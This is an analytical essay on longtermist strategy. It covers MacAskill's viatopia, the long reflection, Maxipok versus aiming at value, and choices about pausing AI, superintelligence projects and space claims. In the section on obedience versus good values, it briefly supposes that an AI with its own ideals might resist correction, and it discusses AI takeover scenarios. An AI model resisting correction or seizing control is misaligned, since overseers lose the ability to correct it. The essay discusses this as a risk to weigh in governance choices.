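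In the earlier example, *S* is 0.8, 9 per cent of surviving futures are worth 1, and the rest are worth 0.01. Learning only whether humanity survived would remove about 2 per cent of the variance, because most surviving futures are worth almost as little as extinction. Learning the state of the world in 2100 would remove a third if, for example, about a quarter of the surviving worlds then had a 37.5 per cent chance of a great future and the rest had none.

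The claim that most of the reduction in variance comes from causes other than survival depends on great futures being rare. If every surviving future were worth 0.1, survival would account for all the variance. The claim that the total reduction is a third is much bolder, because with numbers like these it means that great futures will be out of reach before 2100 in about three-quarters of the worlds where humanity survives.

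MacAskill gives the estimate as his own view, without a calculation. It depends heavily on AGI arriving this century, which Metaculus forecasters put at 90 per cent when he wrote, and on AGI leading to explosive growth, which he thinks more likely than not. He once doubted that we live at an unusually important time. In an earlier interview for 80,000 Hours, he said he changed his mind partly because people who reasoned from the details of the pandemic, solar power and AI had predicted better than those who expected broad trends to continue. He had checked this only informally, and he acknowledged that superforecasters don't share many of his views.

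In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill compares today's moral culture to molten glass, which people can still shape before it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a review on the academic blog Crooked Timber, points out that the book elsewhere describes the modern world as culturally homogeneous. If that is right, some of today's moral culture may already be hard to change.

Even from a correct estimate, we couldn't infer how much anyone can influence the outcome. If a coin toss in 2060 decided who owned the galaxies, the variance would fall sharply after the toss, but nobody could have changed the result. An effect can also last without mattering, as in Tarsney's example of a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which will probably still be there in a million years.

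He also worries that civilisation could survive without staying good. If societies drift between good and bad values forever, ensuring that a civilisation exists might be worth close to nothing on average. He doubts its value would be that low, because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly. The mechanisms MacAskill describes would stop the drift, but this helps only if values are good at that point.

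We can be fairly confident that some choices would improve the far future. On nearly every moral view, a sadist who ruled forever would be a disaster, so preventing one seems good even over a billion years. It is much harder to say whether giving digital minds the vote or dividing the galaxies equally would make the far future better, because the answer depends on the moral questions that people disagree about most. Yet these choices could make the difference between a decent future and a near-best one. The case for present influence is therefore stronger for avoiding terrible futures than for reaching near-best ones, where MacAskill thinks most of the value lies.

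## Intermediate targets: viatopia and the long reflection

Someone who can't tell which choices lead to a near-best future might still put later people in a good position to find out. MacAskill calls such a position "viatopia", which roughly means "by way of this place". In an essay Forethought published in January 2026, he compares aiming for viatopia to a teenager getting a good education to keep her options open when she has no idea what she wants from life. He also compares it to travellers lost in the wilderness climbing to higher ground to look around.

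### Blueprints and repairs

Utopians decide what the ideal society looks like and aim directly for it. MacAskill thinks this approach has a bad record, because one generation's vision of a perfect society tends to appal later generations, and he expects that ours would too. In his interview for 80,000 Hours, he gave the modern example of building an AI that holds its makers' preferred moral view, such as classical utilitarianism, and handing the world over to it.

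The main alternative is to solve urgent problems one at a time, without any picture of where society should end up. Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar approach "protopianism". Popper thought it let people learn from their mistakes, because a government that changes one thing at a time can see whether each change worked. MacAskill likes much about this approach, but he doubts it can cope when many huge problems arrive together. It gives people no way to decide whether to speed up AI and cure diseases sooner, or slow it down while they learn to coordinate.

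Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying advanced AI by ten years would lead to 200 million deaths that the technology would have prevented, but would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. Among the 8 billion people alive now, that reduction would save about 80 million lives in expectation, so the delay looks worthwhile only if we also count future generations. Whether to count them is a question about longtermism, and a protopian who cared about the far future would choose the delay too. Viatopia adds a concern with whether the survivors could still change course.

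### What such a society would have

MacAskill's idea of societal primary goods is based on the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. Societal primary goods are the equivalent for a whole society. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk.

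By definition, these goods help a society pursue any aim, including a terrible one. A regime that wanted to fill space with prisons would also find abundance and advanced technology useful. So reaching a near-best future depends mostly on MacAskill's other conditions, which concern how a society chooses its direction. Many futures should remain possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win over time, and decision procedures should help people get what they value. The arrangement should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. He calls the list provisional.

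These conditions can conflict. Keeping risk very low might require close surveillance of anyone who could build a dangerous weapon, and people under surveillance may be less willing to defend unpopular ideas. MacAskill told Wiblin that he cares more about the open questions than about his current answers. He asks how widely power should be spread, whether AIs or future generations should have any, when people should make the biggest decisions, and whether to make them by voting or through markets.

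MacAskill is most confident that power should be widely distributed, because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral view even after reflecting. Some people who worry about existential risk prefer power to be concentrated, because fewer powerful actors means fewer who could cause a catastrophe. MacAskill thinks this is "not an insane view".

The January essay left the concrete picture for later. MacAskill's essays from the following months cover parts of it, including a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion and the character of AI systems. In the interview he connected AI character to reflection. When someone brings an AI an ethical dilemma, it could work out what they want at that moment or help them examine their values.

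### Is the idea empty?

Wiblin asked whether the concept is vacuous, since it seems to say that we should get into a position from which we are likely to reach a very good future. MacAskill accepted that it isn't "the most substantive thing", but defended it as a framework for organising our thinking that leads to different recommendations from its rivals.

MacAskill's definition of viatopia rules out a world dictatorship only in combination with his arguments about convergence and compromise. Someone confident enough in convergence to accept a world dictator could call that dictatorship a viatopia without contradicting the definition. If MacAskill is wrong, and a safe, free and rich society is already nearly as good as possible, then viatopia is easy to reach and, as he admits, not very interesting.

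"On track" is also vague. Suppose one society has a 40 per cent chance of a future worth 0.9 and otherwise gets one worth 0. Another has a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 0.9 and otherwise gets one worth 0.5. The first is more likely to reach a near-best future, but its expected value is 0.36, against 0.54 for the second. The definition doesn't settle which is closer to viatopia.

### Security first, then reflection

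Viatopia generalises the long reflection, an older proposal that MacAskill and Ord both promoted. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, in which existential risk is low and stays low. This requires both getting out of immediate danger and building safeguards that last. Humanity then reflects at length on what is valuable, which is the long reflection, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its full potential. Dividing up space among rival moral views is another candidate for viatopia.

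The safeguards matter because even a moderate risk accumulates over the centuries. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies, notes that if the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of about one in six per century, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 84 per cent. If the risk halved every century instead, humanity would have about a 70 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely.

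The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, described the reflection as a long period in which civilisation works out "what is ultimately of value", perhaps with improved cognitive ability. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, reproduces the passage, in which the institute suggests that the reflection might come before any irreversible decision such as whether to spread to the stars. Supporters disagree enormously about how long it should last. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes a summary with estimates ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years, which MacAskill floated in 2018. The length determines how safe the world has to be first:

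| Length of reflection | Highest risk per century that leaves a 90% chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 500 years | 1 in 48 |
| 20,000 years | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 95,000 |

A long reflection would put few galaxies out of reach. Our descendants could reach a region with a radius of roughly 16 billion light years, but because space is expanding, that radius shrinks by about one light year a year. The region loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or about four of its 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, a 10,000-year reflection would lose about two millionths of the value. If the risk of catastrophe were one in 10,000 per century, that risk would reduce the expected value by about 1 per cent over the same period, or 5,000 times as much. So someone with a linear view should worry far more about a catastrophe during the wait than about the galaxies lost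 to it.

### Would reflection mean stagnation?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection would require something close to tyranny. Many people make similar small choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He argues that preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, enough to deserve the name "world government". He thinks people would get used to a static society and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, and he sees "a very real possibility that this regime could continue forever".

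Some replies to *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted much of this. One commenter agreed that the prospect was rather dystopian but preferred it to AI destroying humanity, and noted that people lived in nearly static societies for most of history. That shows people can tolerate stasis, but not that they reflect well in it. Another thought the dispute came down to values, because in his book *The Age of Em* Hanson describes a future of competing copies of human minds without horror. Hanson answered that he did have values, and that such a future might contain more of what he values than today's world does.

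Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to give themselves longer to think about especially important actions. MacAskill's current proposals look more like this than like a halt to all change. But if the rest of society keeps changing, people's values will change with it, and the reflection won't have a fixed starting point.

Another objection, raised by Stocker in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* and by Hanson, is that making the world safe would already involve the irreversible choices that people were supposed to postpone, such as which institutions to make permanent. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Long reflection* adds that if reducing risk and keeping moral options open constantly conflict, it may be a mistake to assign them to separate stages. This seems right. Existential security comes in degrees, so people would have to weigh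 the two aims against each other at every step.

Even a peaceful pause might make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique of the version in MacAskill's 2022 book, warns that restricting physical progress could undermine both rationality and the capacity for moral progress. In a discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition* on the Alignment Forum, one participant argued that without strong competition, societies can quickly slip into bad habits of reasoning, and nobody knows how to prevent it. The reply was that there is little evidence of permanent, widespread backsliding. History offers no direct test, because no society has stayed rich, safe and free of rivals for centuries.

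### Would good markets do the job?

Some readers of the viatopia essay suggested that we may already know what a good intermediate state looks like. They proposed keeping several competing superintelligences, taxing activities that harm others, and relying on markets to reach the best future without anyone having to define it.

Ideal competitive markets provably reach an efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but this is a weak guarantee. If machines do all the work and one person owns all the machines, it can be efficient for everybody else to have nothing. Governments could redistribute wealth first and then let markets work, but deciding who should own what is a large part of the problem viatopia was meant to address.

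The taxes raise the same difficulty. A tax on a harm should equal its size. Suppose a company creates a contented digital mind for one task and deletes it an hour later. On some moral views this does no harm, while on others the deletion counts as a death. Officials can't set the tax until they have chosen between those views, or at least agreed on a way to compromise. Markets could be an important part of a viatopia, but they can't replace the reflection.

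### Is there time, and who decides?

The long reflection might also reach its conclusions too late to matter. Ord imagined it lasting several centuries, but one commenter on Hanson's critique expected people to settle the question of AGI within a century or two. Readers of the Forethought newsletter raised similar worries about viatopia, and one doubted there would be enough public will to slow down before AI companies make irreversible changes.

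AI might speed up this work, and one of those readers asked whether an aligned superintelligence would be much better than humans at answering such questions. Perhaps it would, but people would still have to accept its answers. Stefan Torges's essay for Forethought, *How long is the long reflection?*, is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If reflection means becoming a different sort of person, faster computers may not shorten it much.

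Another reader objected to the word "we", arguing that if humanity could hold a productive discussion about where to go, it would already have done so, and that expecting a consensus is itself utopian. The best reply is that people can often agree on a procedure when they can't agree on a result. Wiblin compared viatopia to a constitutional convention, and MacAskill liked the analogy. In 1787 a few dozen delegates settled on procedures for the United States that later generations could use and amend.

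The analogy also shows how a convention can go wrong. The delegates protected slavery and barred any amendment that would end the slave trade before 1808. The people who suffered most from the bargain had no seat at the convention. Later generations could amend the document, but slavery ended only after a civil war, too late for those who had already died enslaved. Animals, digital minds and people not yet born could likewise be left out of a convention about superintelligence and harmed by what it decides.

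### What open options are worth

Options are valuable if people will learn something before they choose. Suppose humanity has two possible uses for the galaxies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0.1, and is 60 per cent sure which is better. Choosing now is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If people wait, reflection has a chance *q* of revealing the answer, and there is a chance *d* that a catastrophe ends everything first. Waiting is then worth

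(1 − *d*)(*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.64)

If *q* is 50 per cent, waiting is better as long as *d* is below 22 per cent. If *q* is 10 per cent, *d* has to be below about 5 per cent. Waiting also helps only if people act on what they learn. If those in power would ignore the answer half the time, a *q* of 50 per cent is effectively 25 per cent, and the limit on *d* falls to 12 per cent.

Keeping every option open is a poor rule, because one of those options is a cruel regime taking over for good, which would close all the others. If that is the danger in waiting, and such a regime is worth −1, the limit on *d* falls from 22 to 10 per cent.

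MacAskill's solution is "lock-out", his term for deliberately locking in an open-ended process. His example is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100, so that space doesn't go to whoever seizes it first, before anybody has worked out how to share it. Wiblin pointed out that if lock-in is easy in general, a good process is easier to lock in, but so is a bad outcome.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants its AI model Claude to have, sets a related aim. It says that humanity needn't get everything about the transition right but does need to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". It also describes good values as real care combined with practical wisdom, rather than a fixed set of correct values. This fits the viatopian preference for being able to correct course over knowing the right destination. Avoiding irrecoverable mistakes is a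 lower bar than viatopia, though, because a society could avoid them all and still never think hard about what to do with its future.

One newsletter reader proposed going further, to viatopia "all the way down", in which society never settles on a final answer about how to live. This would protect people from committing to a vision that only seemed excellent. But if they also refused to make any irreversible use of distant resources, then on a linear view they would lose nearly all the possible value. A society could avoid this loss by using some galaxies while it continued to argue about the rest.

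### No neutral ground

An intermediate target is supposed to suit people who disagree about the best future, but they also disagree about delay, stability and pluralism. Someone who thinks only people alive now matter will see no benefit in a reflection that ends after those people have died. An environmentalist who wants space left untouched gets what she wants for as long as space settlement is banned. Someone who believes in one true faith may think a world that protects every other faith is organised around error.

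Pluralism can also fail in several ways. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) connects viatopia to Robert Nozick's idea that utopia would consist of many different communities, which people could join or leave. Its analysis depends on how well each community maintains its own culture and how easily people and ideas can cross its borders.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
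| Strong cultures | Sealed enclaves that nobody can leave | Many cultures that learn from each other |
| Weak cultures | Stagnation and the loss of any shared identity | One culture spreads everywhere |

Only the top right cell is attractive, and even there the borders need some protection against a hostile takeover. Ramsahoye also worries about "perpetual pluralism", in which different cultures last indefinitely but nothing favours the morally better ones. A viatopia that merely let every view survive could end in perpetual pluralism.

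It would be enough for MacAskill if most people preferred the waystation to the likely alternatives, including war and rule by somebody else's faction, even if it weren't perfectly neutral. The objection about people alive now depends on what the waystation delays. A ban on settling the stars wouldn't delay cures, and people alive today could enjoy abundance while their descendants debated what to do with the galaxies. But if AI is slowed down, some people alive now could die as a result, and defenders of viatopia have to admit that those people may not share the longtermist reasons for the delay.

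### How to tell whether we are getting closer

MacAskill's lists contain no thresholds or measurements. The table proposes some observable signs that a society is nearer to viatopia.

| Sign | Support | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates of catastrophic risk are low and still falling | Forethought's societal primary goods, Ord's existential security | A dictatorship could also be very safe |
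| No one person, company or country could impose a permanent decision | MacAskill's interview for 80,000 Hours | Too many actors might be able to cause a catastrophe |
| Binding rules postpone choices that nobody could undo | MacAskill's idea of lock-out | Promises not to settle the stars are cheap while nobody can get there |
| Each postponement has an end date that a small group can't extend | None directly, but it would answer Hanson's worry about vetoes | The date could arrive before anyone is ready |
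| People can leave their communities, and ideas cross borders | Ramsahoye | One culture may be absorbing the others |
| Science and practical experiments continue | *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* | The progress may be mostly in weapons |
| Powerful people change course after losing an argument | MacAskill's steering conditions, in general terms | Skilful manipulation would look the same |

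Abundance is a societal primary good, but it is missing from the table because it would probably appear in almost any future with advanced AI. A sign is useful only if it is much more likely in a viatopia than elsewhere. Suppose we start out 20 per cent confident that a society is on track. If 95 per cent of societies that are on track have abundance, and 90 per cent of those that aren't also have it, seeing abundance raises our confidence only to 21 per cent. If the figures for widely shared power are 80 per cent and 20 per cent, seeing it raises our confidence to 50 per cent.

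The last sign in the table is the hardest to check. Researchers could give citizens' assemblies a case with a planted factual error or broken inference and see whether the members find it. That would test whether a group can spot bad reasoning, which is part of letting better arguments win, but not whether it can recognise a better moral view. To test that, researchers would already have to know which view was better.

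## Value, survival or open options as the guide to decisions now

Aiming for viatopia means keeping the best outcomes reachable. Someone making decisions about advanced AI could instead try to raise the expected value of the future directly, or focus on ensuring humanity's survival. These three aims often lead to the same decision, so the interesting cases are those where they conflict.

### The case for survival first

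Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argues that if space could hold vast numbers of happy people, a total utilitarian should care more about reducing existential risk than about settling space quickly. Each year of delay loses some of those lives, but the reachable region shrinks by only about one part in five billion a year. Cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is therefore worth roughly 50 million years of delay. Bostrom's own figure was over 10 million years. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his conclusion that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". His maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe, extends that advice beyond utilitarians.

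Survival is also good according to most moral views. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for deciding. The commenter worried that aiming for more than survival leads towards "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which one group decides for everyone.

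Extinction is also a near-term danger, and nobody can undo it, whereas people who survive with a mediocre society may still improve it. Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would move towards the best course over time. If so, we can leave the quality of the future to our descendants.

### Are futures all or nothing?

MacAskill and Assadi test this by splitting the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, with 0 marking the figures without the action and 1 the figures with it. The action then adds

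(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", and the part after it is the action's "trajectory impact". Maxipok counts only the existential impact.

In one example, terrorists will soon be able to build a weapon that kills everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If there are no other risks and the future is otherwise worth 1, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the right choice, but it would raise the future's expected value only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

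Maxipok would still be a reliable guide if trajectory impacts were always tiny. MacAskill and Assadi think its supporters rely on what they call Dichotomy, the claim that possible futures cluster tightly around two values, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing we do can put the future anywhere else.

One way to defend Dichotomy is to say that surviving civilisations all converge on the best future. An immortal dictator is a counterexample, since he could learn what is good and not care. Another defence is that value has a low ceiling, but if the badness of suffering has no matching floor, futures could still lie anywhere from slightly good to appalling.

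The most interesting defence says that the best use of resources is so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to it count. MacAskill and Assadi make this precise by requiring ordinary good uses to be worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as the best ones. They ask hedonists to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years no better than being unconscious. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is several thousand times better than those moments should take the three days. MacAskill and Assadi find the ten years better, or at least not clearly worse. But they add that human intuitions may be a poor guide to what designed minds could feel, and end up agnostic.

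This condition is much stronger than the claim that great futures are a narrow target. In the earlier example where the logarithms of value followed a bell curve, fewer than 1 per cent of uses reached half the value of the top one. But ordinary uses were still worth about 7 per cent of the top one on average, which is about 70 times too much for the defence to work. So someone can accept nearly everything Moorhouse and MacAskill say about narrow targets and still reject Dichotomy.

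MacAskill and Assadi's main argument against Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up space. If some use their share superbly and others waste theirs, the future could be worth almost anything between 0 and 1. A commenter replied that dividing space among a vast number of groups would have the opposite effect. Suppose each of 10,000 equal groups has a 10 per cent chance of using its share perfectly and otherwise wastes it. The total will almost certainly fall between 0.09 and 0.11, so surviving futures will all be worth about the same. That is a good point about variation due to chance, but rules made before the division could raise every group's chance to 20 per cent, doubling the total.

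Even if Dichotomy is true, survival may not be the top priority. In the example where 9 per cent of surviving futures are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0.01, a future worth 0.01 could count as an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom's category of flawed realisation seems to allow. If it does count, and the chance of survival is 80 per cent, the chance of an "OK outcome" is only 7.2 per cent. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 9 per cent. Someone who followed Maxipok could then gain far more by turning mediocre futures into great ones, as MacAskill advises.

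Another commenter argued that Maxipok, as a rule of thumb, should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, and complained that *Against Maxipok* never shows that its alternative does better. *Against Maxipok* proposes working on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is low. With survival at 80 per cent and quality at 10 per cent, an event qualifies if it could change survival by 0.08 of a percentage point, or quality by 0.01 of a percentage point. The threshold is a reasonable way to draw up a list of challenges, but it doesn't rank them.

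### Can anyone act on the aim of value?

The case for aiming directly at value is that the quality of the future probably has much more room to improve than the chance of survival does. The case is weakest on tractability, and MacAskill says it depends on how compelling the concrete actions are. He has drawn up a long list of actions but warns that many will turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

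Some of these measures look like ordinary good governance. Armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company or faction controls all of it. Developers could train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They could also tighten security so that even senior executives can't give a model a secret loyalty. An independent agency could rate models on whether they improve their users' judgement. Donors could buy computing time for AI systems to research questions about the long-run future, once the systems are good enough.

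MacAskill points out that researchers have known for decades about better voting methods than choosing one name from a list, yet he knows of no major institution that has adopted them to a significant degree. He uses this to argue that future leaders won't automatically choose good procedures, because changing a procedure changes who holds power. But it is also evidence that pushing for better procedures may achieve little.

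The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on this choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. According to *Existential Choices Debate Week*, participants judged the claim that extra work does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by improving the futures in which we survive. In *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, the forum explained that users could place their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and attach a comment. One participant observed that people kept asking what anybody could do to make the future better, and David Manheim wrote his post about tractability.

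The wording makes the votes hard to interpret. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so an AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would not have caused extinction. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* therefore thought nearly all existential risk from AI concerned the value of futures where "we" survive. Under this definition, someone working to prevent an AI takeover should disagree with the statement, although most people would say she is protecting survival. Another participant put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1 per cent this century, which leaves very little to gain from reducing it. Several people said that much of the work serves both aims.

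### What keeping options open adds

Keeping options open overlaps with both of the other aims. Extinction closes every option, so this aim includes keeping existential risk low. It also includes preventing a dictator or a careless treaty from locking in a future a tenth as valuable as it could have been, which someone aiming at value also wants. The particular advantage of keeping options open is that people can pursue it without knowing which future is best, so they can cooperate with others who have different ideals.

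Keeping options open is a less helpful guide when a decision can't wait. An AI model has some character from the day people start using it, and a company building superintelligence has some chain of command. People have to choose these things, even if only provisionally.

The table shows how each aim most naturally answers four decisions.

| Decision | Survival | Value | Open options |
|---|---|---|---|
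| Slow an intelligence explosion? | Yes, if rivals slow down too or are far behind | Yes, if people use the time to decide better | Yes, because it postpones many permanent choices at once |
| One superintelligence project or several? | One, to end the race | Several, or one with power divided inside it | Several, or one under temporary rules |
| Obedient AI or AI with good values? | Obedient | More weight on good values | Obedient, but never to one person alone |
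| Early claims on space? | Little at stake, unless a claimant could dominate Earth | Fair rules before anyone makes claims | A temporary ban |

### Slowing down

All three aims favour slowing an intelligence explosion if everyone slows down together. MacAskill thinks even political leaders would want this, because an economy that doubles every six months would threaten those now in power. The obstacle is that one country might race ahead while the other holds back. He is fairly hopeful, since spying would probably expose cheating and the other country could then speed up too. Limits on new chips or power stations would be easier to check than limits on software, but better software might be enough to drive the explosion without new hardware.

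He also argues that the United States could secure China's cooperation by offering it a share of the benefits, since a guaranteed 80 per cent of very large benefits is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of them. That holds for a country that is easily satisfied, but a country that values resources linearly would value the two equally.

The aims differ on timing. In April 2026, when the forum invited readers to question Moorhouse about the essays, two participants debated whether to pause AI development now or later. One preferred an international pause in two years to one today, because more capable AI could then help with the problems, perhaps making the pause ten times as useful. The other replied that an early pause could set a precedent that makes a later one easier. AI learns best where data is plentiful or feedback is quick, and philosophy and long-term strategy have neither.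 A system that could speed up coding and persuasion might therefore be useless, or worse, on the questions that matter most for a good future.

Someone who cares mainly about survival can give more weight to a later pause if she expects AI to be good at the technical work of making itself safe. The argument for an early pause is stronger for someone aiming at value, who needs AI advisers to be good at philosophy. The participant who preferred to wait thought current systems were already fairly good at philosophy and strategy, and didn't see what a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved.

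### One project or several

A single project would remove the pressure to cut corners and leave fewer people able to cause a disaster. But MacAskill worries that if superintelligent labour came to make up more than 99 per cent of the economy, the project's board might end up governing the world. The project's managers would decide whom the superintelligence obeys, and the board would probably have the final say wherever the rules were unclear.

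Under the formula for existential and trajectory impact, a small drop in the expected quality of the future can cancel a gain in survival. Suppose a project raises the chance of survival from 80 to 85 per cent but concentrates power, which lowers expected quality from 10 to 9 per cent. Expected value falls from 0.080 to 0.0765. It would break even if quality fell only to about 9.4 per cent. Nobody can estimate quality that precisely, so a person who follows Maxipok and a person who aims at value could look at the same evidence and reasonably choose differently.

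MacAskill prefers arrangements meant to provide the safety of a single leader without concentrating power in one ruler. They include one leading country with several companies and strong protections against a coup, a coalition of democracies that balance each other, and a fully global project. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have bargaining power because they make essential parts of the chip supply chain, and he would like that power to grow.

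Intelsat, a multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, is the model for keeping options open. It began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent terms started after five years, and those terms came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped to bring in countries other than the United States. A superintelligence project could also begin under interim agreements, but Intelsat's members didn't have to worry that one partner would be all-powerful by the time talks on permanent terms began.

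### Obedience or good values

An AI is value-aligned if it wants to do good, and corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Developers can also rely on control, which means making sure an AI can't do harm even if it tries. Someone focused on survival will put corrigibility and control first, since both still protect people if the AI's values turn out wrong.

MacAskill gives two reasons for someone aiming at value to care more about the AI's own values. First, leaders will rely on AI advice, and an adviser of good character might push back against selfish or cruel plans that an obedient one would carry out. Second, if an AI takes over, its values will determine whether it leaves humans a flourishing Earth and builds something good elsewhere, or fills space with something worthless or horrific.

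It is easy to overrate how much giving an AI good values would help after a takeover. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a takeover that leads to nothing of value, and human-run futures are worth 0.1 on average. If work on the AI's values gives takeover futures a one-in-ten chance of being as good as human-run ones, expected value rises by 0.001. If the same work makes a takeover just over one percentage point more likely, for example because an AI with its own ideals resists correction, the gain disappears. MacAskill himself says that developers who fail badly enough to lose control have probably also failed to give the AI good values. The argument that an AI with good values would give better advice seems stronger, because it also applies if there is no takeover.

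He would like AI to be uncertain about morality and to want whatever is actually good. An AI that reasons about morality in a slightly wrong way might correct its mistakes, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. But he doubts companies will build AI that is uncertain in this way, since they want models that are predictable and uncontroversial.

Someone who wants to keep options open has reason to prefer corrigible AI, which people can retrain after they change their minds. But an AI that obeys one person completely is the ideal tool for closing off everyone else's options. A model that accepts correction from a legitimate process and refuses to help anyone seize power can still be retrained without becoming that tool.

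### Claims on space

Space matters least to someone who cares only about survival. The exception is the danger that a country or company captures most of the Sun's output, about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and outgrows everyone else without fighting. For someone who aims for value or open options, decisions about who owns distant galaxies could affect nearly everything that ever happens.

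Since 2015, US law has given American citizens and companies the right to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. MacAskill suggests a rule that no single country or company may harness most of the Sun's output, or claim most of the reachable stars and galaxies, this century. The rule could take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Ord proposed adding a clause to new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Few people would object to such a clause today, because almost no one expects to make the journey.

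That is also the weakness of these proposals. In the April 2026 discussion, Moorhouse agreed that we shouldn't expect binding space treaties to hold. He thought space deserved more research but shouldn't be effective altruism's next big cause. If he is right about treaties, early rules would be useful mostly for setting the expectations that later negotiators start from.

MacAskill would make major new laws explicitly temporary. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A term that long would be far too long if an intelligence explosion compressed decades of change into a few years, so MacAskill suggests that a law could expire once a certain amount of computation has been done. Each renewal would give the powerful a chance to rewrite the rules, and he accepts that countries might waste huge resources competing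 for influence beforehand. Someone who puts value first might therefore prefer to make a fair division permanent while power is still roughly balanced.

### Does ambition license seizing power?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's arithmetic, described earlier, suggests that someone with a billionth of the world's power would do better to improve everyone's chances slightly than to multiply her own power by 100. If so, she has reason not to try to take charge, even if she thinks almost every future is a waste by her standards.

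The calculation is different for someone who starts with a millionth of the world's power, as many politicians and executives probably do. By the same reasoning, multiplying that power by 100 would secure a thousandth of what total control would achieve, compared with a millionth for an ordinary person. A politician or executive in this position would therefore need another reason to hold back.

MacAskill gives some reasons against grabbing power that apply to powerful people too. Others resist people who grab power, so a powerful person may achieve more by pursuing goals they share. If she didn't know which person she was going to be, she would want everyone to enlarge the total instead of fighting over shares. She also shouldn't trust herself, because power might tempt her, change what she wants, or surround her with people who never disagree. Evolution may even have favoured people who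 sincerely believe they would rule well but look after themselves once in power.

MacAskill acknowledges that these reasons don't rule out all pursuit of influence. Abolitionists and campaigners for women's votes spent decades building influence. He favours methods that work better when you are right, such as arguing in public, and institutions that spread power around.

Putting survival first doesn't remove the temptation to seize power. The strong world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example is a seizure of power that Maxipok would justify, and "we must act or everyone will die" can win support for a coup at least as well as a promise of utopia can.

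### Gambling with people who are alive

On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction can be better than a guaranteed pleasant world. With 8 billion people alive, that gamble would kill 3.2 billion in expectation, and taking it on everyone's behalf would be monstrous.

Moorhouse said in the forum discussion that the plan with the highest expected value might not be the right plan. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* makes the more general point that knowing which outcomes are best doesn't settle whether morality requires us to maximise expected goodness. Someone could accept the whole scale of value and still refuse large risks. But caution may not favour survival, as the paper's title hints, because a person who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might fear a future full of suffering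 more than an empty one.

Most of the measures on MacAskill's list wouldn't put living people in more danger, but some might. He says giving AI systems too many rights too early could make loss of control more likely. If that raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one percentage point, the expected number of deaths would rise by 80 million, and people alive today could fairly ask who had agreed to that risk on their behalf.

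### Repeating the errors of past utopias

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill admits that thinking about better futures can seem "creepily Utopian" and that some twentieth-century utopian movements did extraordinary harm. He therefore distrusts any narrow picture of the ideal and offers viatopia as the alternative.

A reader in the April 2026 discussion doubted that this went far enough. He compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and suggested improving the ship instead of steering for one small island that, by Moorhouse and MacAskill's account, it would probably miss. He cited Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, which describes cases where the nearest improvement leads away from the ideal.

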